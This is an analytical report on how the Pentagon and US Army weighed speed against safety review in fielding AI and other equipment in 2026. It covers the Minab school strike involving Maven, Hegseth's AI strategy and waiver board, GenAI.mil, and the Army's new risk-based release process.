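The most detailed account of what caused the strike on the Iranian elementary school comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, reports that US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change by 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

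The officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. The Nimrod's safety case had failed in a similar way, with each organization assuming another had done the checking.

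The officials listed AI as one of several causes, along with old images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates what they said. Even without AI, the old record could have led to the same strike if a hurried planner had trusted it.

AI's exact role is still uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). "Recommended" could mean that a model picked out the building and ranked it highly, or that the platform displayed an old entry from a target list. No public evidence shows whether Claude or Grok processed any information about the school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but we still don't know what that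 person checked.

The official inquiry, which began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, could answer these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. By late October, the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry's findings.

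### Approving a target and checking it

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and critics said that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The head of the intelligence agency that ran Project Maven said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. At that rate, one person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each recommendation, and a hundred people sharing the work would have six minutes for each. The pace was slower on the first day of the war, with about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If 50 people were checking at any given time, they could have spent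 72 minutes on each target. The Pentagon has not said how many people checked the targets, so the pace alone does not prove that the checks were careless.

More time would not have helped a reviewer at Minab who looked only at the same outdated record the software used. Authenticating a target requires separate evidence, such as a recent image or a second database. Reviewers also need a reason to look for that evidence, and they are less likely to see one when the software's proposal looks certain. This automation bias is a risk even when they have plenty of time.

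Testers could measure this by adapting the Army's 2015 test at Fort Bliss. They could plant outdated records in Maven, including records of military sites that have since become schools or clinics, and count how many both the software and the reviewers missed. They could do this without combat and repeat it each time the Pentagon changed the language model.

Congress knew little about how the military was using AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, saying he was confident that a person was in the loop during strikes. House members have since proposed that the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

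### Fewer people to look for mistakes

The Pentagon had cut the staff most likely to find errors like the one at Minab. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told lawmakers that nine of the ten people there who worked on reducing civilian harm had moved to other posts in the past year, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully met any goal in its civilian-harm plan the previous year. Officials disputed parts of this finding and said commands had made progress.

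Cooper also said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. On the same day, the inspector general reported that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm and could have helped corroborate such reports, according to The Intercept (2026). In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon was using AI, including Maven, more for both targeting and limiting civilian harm, while cutting staff at its civilian-protection center. AI might help a smaller staff search for schools near a target, but that staff would also have to find the AI's mistakes.

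The military had struggled to trace AI's role in earlier strikes. In 2024 Moore said publicly that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in a night of US strikes. When people later asked about civilian deaths in Iraq from reported AI-enabled strikes that year, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. The record that Kreps wants for every AI recommendation would have made it much easier to determine whether the military had used AI.

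## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy: new models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the Iran war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that ordered the Pentagon to put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. In the same memo, he listed testing and network authorization among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. Army units in Afghanistan had spent months asking headquarters for better software, but this time headquarters was pushing for new software.

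### What Hegseth ordered

The 30-day order applies to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In the Department of War memo, Hegseth tells the office to set a delivery schedule with vendors and makes fast delivery "a primary procurement criterion". A company that takes three months to deliver a new model may lose the contract.

The passage on blockers covers data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The word "other" implies that Hegseth counts testing itself among the policies that slow fielding, although the passage could also be a call to remove whatever slows testing down.

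He also writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. He gives no estimate of either risk. He may well be right about a chatbot that fills in travel forms and wrong about software that ranks targets, but he doesn't distinguish between the two in the memo.

Part of the strategy corrects an imbalance. Carroll found that officials who authorize software answer for breaches but not for delays. Now the CDAO must report monthly on the speed of its main projects, and anyone who refuses its request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth did not ask for a similar report on errors, so officials who approve a bad tool may never hear about it, even though they can expect questions within weeks if they hold up a good one.

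The one new benchmark he ordered for the models is for "objectivity", mainly to exclude those with ideological "tuning". It might also catch some invented facts, but a model with no political slant can still misread a satellite image.

### The board that can waive requirements

The memo also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. The board may waive "non-statutory requirements", which are the Pentagon's own rules rather than those Congress wrote into law. Hegseth said in a January speech that the team could take other obstacles to the deputy secretary, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

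The board therefore cannot waive Congress's rules on operational testing of major programs or the test director's legal independence. But much of safety review rests on policy alone. The Pentagon conducts legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons is also policy. Hegseth did not name either as a blocker, and no waiver could suspend the law of war, but the wording of the board's authority does not exclude the reviews or the directive.

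The under secretary responsible for rapid adoption is also responsible for the board that can waive the checks on it, a conflict of interest similar to that of the Nimrod's project team. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the same under secretary in August 2025; the office had previously reported to the deputy secretary. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) adds that Hegseth made the under secretary the department's "single CTO", or chief technology officer, accountable for results.

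A public list of the board's waivers is hard to find. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has cleared away internal barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but they do not name any test the board waived. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or set an end date for them. Congress was stricter with the 2004 waiver power for urgent purchases, which the defense secretary could use only after personally justifying it in writing. Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether the board has mostly removed duplicate paperwork or skipped tests that would have found faults.

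### How use turns into money

Hegseth wants AI systems to compete for funding. The CDAO is to measure how much people use each system and how it affects their mission. The Pentagon will then decide which systems to fund and which to retire, based "principally" on these measurements.

Suppose analysts have two planning tools and mostly use one. The next budget favors that tool because its usage figures are higher. The Pentagon retires the other, its users switch, and the popular tool's figures rise again. This gives operators influence over which tools are funded. The analysts in Afghanistan who preferred Palantir needed generals and members of Congress to argue for it, but under this system their daily choices would have counted in the budget decision.

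Users can reward only what they notice. For example, one summarizing tool might have 40,000 regular users and get one figure in 50 wrong, while a slower one has 25,000 and gets one in 500 wrong. If people rarely check the figures, the less accurate tool gets the funding. The "mission impact" measures could correct this if they included errors, but the memo leaves the design of those measures to the CDAO.

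Orders from above also inflate AI use. Under the same memo, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review, and every service chief and combatant commander must appoint someone to integrate AI. A commander who wants to protect an exercise's funding has a reason to use AI in it whether or not the troops find it helpful. The people who test AI have few users of their own, so a budget based on usage gives them little support.

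### The June memorandum

President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make advanced models available "without delay". It also requires "rigorous" testing and calls for reliable, controllable AI.

The 30-day target for new models comes from Hegseth's January memo. Kane and Chaudhry write that the president's memorandum mandated the use of new models within a month, but its public text contains no such deadline. It gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can adopt new models rapidly. The president also ordered a classified annex, which could contain more.

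Their other, stronger complaint is that the president assigned no office to make sure AI systems are safe and provided no money for the work. The memorandum gives the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and it provides for an AI test range if Congress funds it. But it does not specify who must test each new model before people use it.

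Another rule prohibits any company from having the ability to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers, because a supplier could not quietly replace a tested model with an untested one. But it also prevents a supplier from switching off a model it discovers is dangerous.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The January memo sets no such conditions for the Barrier Removal Board, whose waivers can affect safety more directly.

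### GenAI.mil as an approved channel

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, gives military and civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. It began with Google's Gemini and mainly helps with office work. The services had already built their own tools, including the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, called the earlier models "homebrew". He said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

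That number probably leaves out most people who used public chatbots without approval, because nobody had a good way to count them. GenAI.mil gives such people the kind of secure alternative that Kreps recommended. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three companies' products are cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. This deals with the main danger of public chatbots, that staff will paste sensitive information into them. The clearance covers system and data security, so it is little help in judging whether the answers are right.

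Reports of the platform's growth mix up different counts. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users and the 80,000 as the total at launch. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users by early July. In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people "have used" GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use it "pretty much every day", so the 1.7 million is a total. By Mazol's account, the 80,000 figure also dates from almost a year before the launch.

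Another report from the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), gives a weekly user count higher than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been repeating the July number, or the two officials may have counted users differently.

Even half a million regular users suggests that many people find the platform useful. It is weaker evidence of frontline demand, because most of the work takes place in offices and leaders have pushed hard for staff to use the platform. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, encouraging staff to use it. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a special team is bringing it to units such as the 82nd Airborne Division.

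Staff can also use an approved platform to build tools that nobody has reviewed. By April, they had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks. In February, the whole department had reported 378 uses of AI, so its inventory clearly does not list each agent. An agent that fills in travel forms hardly needs its own safety review, but a user could just as easily build one that summarizes threat reports, and reviewers might not know it existed.

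### What happened to the 30 days

In January Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but it arrived on 31 August. ChatGPT arrived the same day, later than reported in Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). ChatGPT went through months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

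These delays show that security checks remained in place despite the campaign against blockers. They do not prove that the Pentagon missed its 30-day target, because bringing in a new supplier takes more work than updating an existing supplier's model. Kane and Chaudhry say a typical network authorization takes 12 to 18 months and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported one taking less than six months. To meet the target, the CDAO would need to authorize the platform once and then let new models run on it with much lighter checks.

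Testing whether a model does its job well is a separate problem. Suppose a company releases a new model every 90 days, the military starts using each one 30 days after release, and testers need 60 days from the release date. Troops would use each model for 30 days before the results arrive and for another 60 days afterwards. If testing takes 120 days, the results arrive on the day the next model replaces it. Testers could avoid this delay by getting models before their public release, or by preparing automated tests they can rerun on each new version.

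### The people left to review

According to GAO's October report, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which supports safety work across the department, had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization, and that the true number of AI uses was probably higher than 378 (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*).

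The services and agencies do most of the work of reviewing the 378 uses, while the division's three people supply guidance and tools. But the council where the services and agencies discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of them said that meeting would have helped. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. It agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing.

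GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. Four had not identified its operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO report, adds that the Marine Corps could not get the responsible-AI tools on its classified network. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes some of the projects as weapons.

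The sample is too small to represent the department. GAO finished the survey in August 2025, five months before Hegseth's memo, so the strategy did not cause these gaps. Hegseth sped up adoption in a department that was already struggling to oversee its AI.

The Pentagon's independent test office might have filled some of the gaps, but in May 2025 Hegseth gave it seven days to cut roughly half its staff. Kane and Chaudhry add that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

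Congress tried to add capacity through the defense law for fiscal 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the law. Many promote faster adoption, while others require standards and policies for governing AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for a testing environment, a team to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to decide who answers for AI oversight. The department also missed Hegseth's six-month deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's own projects.

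### The case for speed

An outdated model is itself a safety risk. AI models improve so quickly that one held for 18 months of review may make far more mistakes than the model a soldier can use at home. During the review, troops are left with the older model, whose faults could be worse than those of the new one. Long reviews also encourage people to use unapproved public chatbots.

Rival armies will not wait for the Pentagon either. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for slower AI development. If an enemy's staff can find and strike targets in minutes, American troops may die because their own staff takes hours. Carroll's account of civilian deaths while software fixes waited for approval suggests that delay can also harm civilians.

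Much military AI is also fairly harmless. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives the examples of drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting maintenance problems, as AI already does for some Air Force equipment. It argues that human oversight still guards against catastrophic mistakes. By the calculation used earlier for MRAPs, early fielding is worthwhile if faults do little harm each month and people find them quickly. A chatbot that drafts contracts probably meets both conditions.

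Hegseth also wants developers to put AI in operators' hands and collect feedback "within days not years". During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon often sent equipment and never learned whether it worked. A system that records its own use and improves within days would be an advance on that.

### What the critics say

Program managers normally have to justify skipping a test. Because Hegseth calls tests blockers, testers may instead have to justify keeping them to the Barrier Removal Board, often before anyone knows what the tests would find. Deciding well which tests to waive also takes experienced staff, and the Pentagon's acquisition workforce has shrunk through retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

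Kane and Chaudhry support much of the effort to remove barriers. They would speed up network authorization with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring, because a traditional review may be out of date by the time it ends. But they want to keep a separate, independent test of whether a model is accurate enough for its job. They write that a model that has passed only a security review "has no business in a targeting cell". The Pentagon currently relies heavily on vendors' own benchmarks.

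Their example of the danger is from 2003, when Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. The Patriot had decades of testing behind it, so testing alone was not enough. Testers also need to study how crews behave when the system is wrong, which takes longer than running a benchmark.

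Kane and Chaudhry also argue that good testing speeds adoption because operators refuse tools they don't trust. GenAI.mil's growth weakens this argument, because well over a million people tried it without published results on its accuracy. The bigger risk with an articulate chatbot is probably that people trust it too easily.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Few critics want a long review of a tool for drafting contracts, and the White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing. They differ mainly over whether the Pentagon must be able to test a model before using it for dangerous work. The case for speed is weakest for that work, because the people harmed by a bad target list cannot send feedback within days.

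### Can a supplier's limits act as a safety check?

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wanted contract terms barring the Pentagon from using its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. In his January memo, Hegseth had already ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to AI contracts within 180 days. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

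Limits like these can stop a use that the law allows but the supplier considers too dangerous. They do not show whether a model works, and they cover only what the company thought to exclude. The military used Claude to help generate targets in the Iran war, although mistakes in targeting could also kill people. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in letting private companies make such decisions, but they think the government has a weak claim to decide alone while it cannot test the models properly.

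A supplier also has little power over the Pentagon, because the Pentagon can now choose from several other companies and its rules favor those that set fewer limits. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but reportedly negotiated safeguards, including restrictions on domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the safeguards are, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026).

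Courts have disagreed about the government's actions against Anthropic. In August a federal district judge called them "illegal and baseless", but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The ruling still stood in mid-November.

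## The US Army's new release process: checks chosen by risk

In January 2026 Hegseth created a board to waive Pentagon rules. That July the US Army rewrote its rules for materiel release, the decision to issue equipment to soldiers. Under the old process, a program office started with a long list of requirements and tried to remove the ones it didn't need. Now the office picks requirements to fit the risk, and the executive responsible for delivering the equipment decides whether to release it.

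### Full, conditional and urgent release

The U.S. Army regulation *Type Classification, Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2013) shows how the older system worked. A later regulation replaced it before the 2026 reform, so some details may have changed by then.

A full release certified that equipment was safe, met its performance requirements, and had the parts, manuals and maintenance it needed. The regulation listed 32 documents or activities for a full release, 16 of them about safety. Some of the 32 made little sense for some products. An off-the-shelf business system, for example, still needed 21 of them, including an environmental statement and a health hazard assessment.

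A conditional release let soldiers have equipment that did not yet meet every requirement. The program manager wrote a "get-well plan" that listed each shortfall, a temporary workaround, the date of the fix and whether it was funded. A general in the command receiving the equipment had to accept the conditions and state that the need was urgent. The manager then had three years to correct the problems. If the attempts failed, the Army could decide that a shortfall could not be eliminated and still grant a full release, provided the equipment met safety requirements and someone had formally accepted the remaining risk.

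An urgent release was for units deployed or about to deploy. It could begin with a joint urgent-needs request or a written request signed by a general in the unit's chain of command. Army headquarters could also start one, so an urgent release does not prove frontline demand. A safety office summarized the known hazards and the plans to reduce them. The program manager told the unit about all known problems and limits on use, and a general accepted them in writing.

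Each urgent release covered a specific quantity, location and use. The safety office had to review its assessment at least once a year, and sooner if the equipment changed or an accident occurred. Within a year, the equipment also had to be certified to exchange data with other systems, or the Army could remove it from the field. The regulation barred program managers from using urgent releases to catch up on a late schedule, meet a budget deadline or get around the normal process.

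An urgent release required the program office to disclose what it knew. This protected the unit, but much less so against faults that nobody had looked for.

For most programs, the decision belonged to one of the commands that would maintain the equipment, not to the program office. These commands were all part of Army Materiel Command. If ATEC, the Army's test command, objected and the two sides could not agree, the case went to the head of Army Materiel Command. Testers could escalate objections the same way under U.S. Army rules from 2004.

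### What the Army changed

The reform began with a software pilot in 2023, when the Army exempted some programs from its release rules and let them design their own process under Young Bang, a senior acquisition official. Defense One's *The Army Is Tearing Up Its Playbook for Software Upgrades* (2023) describes a related change that four programs were trying that May. The Army had usually passed finished software from the office that built it to another that fixed it, and Bang wanted to end that handover. The Army later used lessons from the release pilot to rewrite its software rules.

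In fall 2025 the Army began a six-month pilot with 26 programs, mainly for hardware and combined hardware-software systems. Some programs followed the new process, while others served as a control group. McCallum (2026) gives the fullest account of the pilot in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*.

Under the new process, a program first assessed how much risk it could tolerate, based on factors such as how urgent the need was, how long the equipment would stay in use, how many units would get it and how complex it was. The program then selected from a library only the requirements that seemed relevant. Finally, it met with specialists in areas such as safety and testing to agree on what evidence the specialists would need for a release decision.

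This makes sense for many products. Fifty scout drones that one brigade needs this month and will use for a year don't require the same paperwork as a truck that the whole Army will drive for 30 years. The early agreements should also prevent a common delay, in which a specialist asks for another test just as the equipment is ready to ship. But the agreements need some flexibility, because a test can reveal a hazard that nobody anticipated.

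The risk factors are less convincing, partly because a program office has to predict how long its equipment will stay in use. In April 1982, the Nimrod's refueling system would have looked like a short-term fix. McCallum mentions no rule requiring a program to redo its assessment if the equipment stays in use longer than planned. The factors McCallum names also leave out how much harm a fault could do, and to whom. For example, a targeting tool might be urgent, simple and used by only one headquarters, but one outdated record in it could still lead to the deaths of a classroom of children.

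The 2013 regulation already let specialists drop irrelevant checks, although McCallum calls the old list of requirements rigid. For software, they had to record each omission in a memo. The bigger change is that a check is now left out unless someone thinks to include it, so an oversight that might once have wasted a few weeks may now let a fault reach soldiers. The best argument for taking that risk is that a long list can itself discourage thought, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

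In July 2026 the Army extended the new process to all its programs and moved the release decision to its portfolio acquisition executives. There are six, and each oversees requirements, contracting, testing and maintenance for an area such as ground maneuver (Marino, 2026, *The Army’s 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities*).

The demand for this reform seems to have come mostly from headquarters and the program offices. McCallum describes complaints about drafting and routing memos but cites no requests from units. Soldiers may still benefit, because some equipment had waited months in administrative review.

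### Safety releases without an expiry date

ATEC has also loosened its safety releases for equipment still on trial. These releases used to specify a unit, a place and an expiry date, but in December 2025 the U.S. Army announced that they could now last much longer, or have no expiry date, as long as the hardware and software stayed the same. ATEC also waives some releases entirely and lets lower-level officials sign others. A group release can cover many types of small, unarmed commercial drones on an approved list, which is reasonable because their hazards are similar.

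An open-ended release that lasts only while the system stays unchanged suits a generator better than AI software. Ukrainian manufacturers have upgraded some drones as often as every month, and at that pace the release would lapse within weeks. ATEC wrote more than 50 safety releases to support three recent events. If 50 systems each had a software update every month, reviewing each version from scratch would take 600 reviews a year.

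ATEC can amend a release quickly, but someone has to tell it about the update. ATEC asks unit safety managers to check that they have the latest release, but the managers may not know that the software has changed, especially if the vendor runs the AI model on its own servers.

Deciding which changes matter is also hard. The 2013 U.S. Army regulation required a new materiel release for fielded software if an update changed more than 25% of its source code. That is a poor measure for AI, because retraining a neural network can change its behavior without changing any source code. The regulation also required a new release for any change that affected safety, but a specialist had to recognize the effect first. It would be better to keep a fixed set of difficult cases, run every new version on them automatically, and send a version back to the testers if its errors increase.

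AI software can also become less reliable when only its surroundings change. A model that recognizes vehicles well on German farmland may do worse in Alaskan snow. The old releases offered some protection because they named a place. Gaydon and Barrett (2026), in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, write that the new releases apply broadly across units and locations. For image-recognition software, dropping the limit on location could be riskier than dropping the expiry date.

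Gaydon, who commands ATEC, and Barrett no longer want safety to be "a binary gate". ATEC now gives a commander a list of hazards, ways to reduce them and the risk that remains, and the commander decides. This works well when a drone might injure its own crew, because the commander knows the crew and what they need to learn from the trial. The commander is less able to judge how often the drone's software mistakes one vehicle for another, unless testers have measured it.

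### What the pilot measured

McCallum, who is responsible for the policy as the Army's lead for materiel release, calls the pilot "a clear success". Programs reported less administrative work, faster decisions and better relations with the safety and test specialists.

The only specific figure is for Launched Effects, a drone program that delivered equipment to soldiers in California and Alaska in April and May 2026. The Army says the new process sped up delivery by over eight months. The pilot lasted only six months, so this figure probably compares the actual delivery date with the one the program had expected, and such forecasts can be too pessimistic. A comparison with the control group would be much better evidence, but McCallum gives no numbers for either group.

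McCallum writes that the Army compared "timelines, workload and outcomes", but reports no safety outcomes, such as injuries, faults found after release or equipment withdrawn from use. No published data therefore supports the claim that the new process preserves safety. McCallum also doesn't explain how the Army assigned programs to each group. If the best-run programs volunteered for the new process, they might have been faster anyway.

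Even with full data, the pilot was too small and short to show that the new process was as safe as the old one. According to a photo caption, 14 programs participated, which would leave 12 in the control group. If the old process let a serious fault through in 5% of programs and the new one doubled that to 10%, there would still be a 23% chance that none of the 14 had such a fault. This calculation assumes that every fault would be discovered within six months, but the Nimrod's fault took many years to cause a fire.

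The Army could learn more by having specialists who had not worked on the 14 programs apply the old list of checks to the programs' equipment. If the checks that the programs had dropped found no serious hazards, that would be fairly good evidence that the programs were right to drop them. McCallum says the Army will assess how well programs carry out the new process, and those assessments could include such a review.

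ATEC's own example of faster testing also overstates the time saved. Gaydon and Barrett write that the Sgt. Stout, an air-defense vehicle, reached its first units in four years, whereas "the entire process" would once have taken seven to 15. But the Army identified the need in 2018 and planned its decision on full-rate production for fiscal 2026, eight years later. Four units received early versions in 2022, and ATEC teams watched soldiers use them in exercises in 2024. Testing was concurrent with use, as with the MRAPs, so soldiers had the vehicle for about two years before testers collected that evidence.

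### Who should make the decision?

The argument for letting the executives decide is that someone should answer for both delay and danger. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, complained that under the old system accountability was "distributed across multiple organizations and functions". A specialist who held up a release might never have to explain the delay to a soldier waiting for the equipment. DVIDS's *Faster Decisions, Better Outcomes*, an article on the Army's new infantry weapons, praises a program in which risk was "explicitly owned" instead of "avoided through delay".

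Federal auditors at GAO support part of this argument. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (3 December 2026), they put the average time to deliver a new weapon system at 12 years and found that the military services still had not fully empowered their portfolio managers to make trade-offs. They compared the services' plans with the practices of leading companies to find ways to deliver useful equipment sooner, so their findings are only weak evidence about who should judge safety.

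The argument for keeping the decision separate is that an executive accountable for both schedule and safety will feel much more pressure about delay. A late delivery embarrasses the executive this year, while a hidden fault may not hurt anyone for ten years, when the executive has another job. After the Nimrod fire, Britain created a safety regulator separate from the teams that buy and support aircraft.

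ATEC, which tests the executives' equipment, has placed a test coordinator with each of the six to help plan evaluations. According to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, the executives report to the Army's Transformation and Training Command on requirements, and to the acquisition chief on buying and developing equipment. The Army describes ATEC as working "in direct support of" the same command. Close contact helps testers find problems while they are still cheap to fix, but it may also make them reluctant to oppose a release that their colleagues have worked toward for years.

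The old separation between developers and approvers also had limits. The maintenance commands that approved most releases were not safety regulators, and two offices, for training devices and for chemical and biological defense, already approved releases of equipment they had developed themselves. The Army might learn more from comparing those two offices' safety records with those of other programs than it did from the six-month pilot.

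Under the 2013 regulation, if testers objected to a release and the release authority could not settle the dispute, it went to a general who did not run the program. McCallum mentions no such process in the new policy. The Army still has to update its formal regulation and could restore the process then. This would add little delay for programs whose testers had no objection, and the executives could still make all other decisions.

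## Which arrangements kept safety review working

The Army's new release process is one of several ways to keep some safety review when people want equipment quickly. The nine cases differ in who asked for the equipment, what they skipped, and who could have stopped it.

| Case | Who asked | What they skipped | Who bore the risk | How faults came to light | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
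| Gun trucks | Truck units and their officers | Nearly all formal checks | Crews, other road users | Attacks, crashes, improvised tests | Unit commanders |
| Nimrod refueling | Headquarters | Long trials in 1982, a careful safety case later | Aircrew | A fatal fire 24 years later | The ministry and the RAF |
| Urgent requests | Units, sometimes after a supplier's proposal | Some testing, many field reports | Troops | Tests, if time allowed; otherwise often never | Commands and headquarters |
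| MRAPs | Marines in Iraq, then Gates and Congress | Little, but tests overlapped with use | Crews | Tests in phases, troops' experience | The program office |
| Palantir | Intelligence units, with the company's help | A direct comparison with the Army's own system | Soldiers on patrol, Afghans | Users' complaints, later field tests | Army headquarters |
| Ukrainian AI drones | Pilots facing jamming; vendors for full autonomy | Measured error rates for AI guidance | Crews, civilians near targets | Crews' complaints, rarely for wrong targets | Units and the ministry |
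| AI in the Iran war | An Air Force team, Central Command, headquarters | Unclear; no public record of a review of the warning tool | Aircrews, Iranian civilians | An inquiry after the school strike | Commanders and Pentagon leaders |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Hegseth and other leaders | Whatever rules the board waives | Troops, people near targets | Users' complaints; no required report on errors | Pentagon leaders |
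| Army release process | Headquarters and program offices | Checks the program office considers irrelevant | Mostly soldiers | No published safety results yet | The executive responsible for delivery |

People discovered faults fastest when those faults soon caused trouble for users. Analysts complained within days about software that crashed, but no Nimrod crew could see fuel collecting near a hot pipe. In most cases, the people who could stop a tool also wanted it used. A good arrangement therefore needs someone who gains nothing from the tool's delivery and has evidence to examine.

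### Orders that wait for test results

Tying purchases to test phases has the best record of these arrangements. The MRAP program tested crew survival first, ordered in batches, and dropped three makers whose trucks fell short. The other makers fixed faults quickly because their next order depended on it. This approach also left the program with 110 to 160 trucks that nobody could use.

This worked partly because the Marines had several makers to choose from. A buyer with only one supplier can hardly threaten to stop buying. The program also had nearly unlimited money, and it still ordered thousands of trucks before operational testing began. The evidence is good, but it comes from one unusual program.

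For software, the Pentagon could tie the number of users to test results. It might give a targeting tool to one headquarters, then to ten more after testers had measured its errors there. Instead, the number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026, while published error rates for its newer models remained hard to find.

### Permission that runs out

An expiry date works best if use stops automatically when nobody renews the permission. Britain's five-year limit on special aircraft clearances and the yearly safety review of the US Army's urgent releases both require someone to reconsider the original decision. The case for them comes mainly from the Nimrod, where equipment fitted for an emergency stayed on the aircraft for years afterwards. There is little public evidence on how often an expiring clearance leads to a new test rather than being renewed without one.

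Expiry dates make sense for equipment that wears out, but permission to use an AI model should also expire when the model changes, as ATEC's new safety releases do.

### Reports from the field

There is fairly strong evidence that requiring busy units to send in reports has mostly failed. GAO found little feedback during the wars, and years later auditors asked for four required assessments and found none of them.

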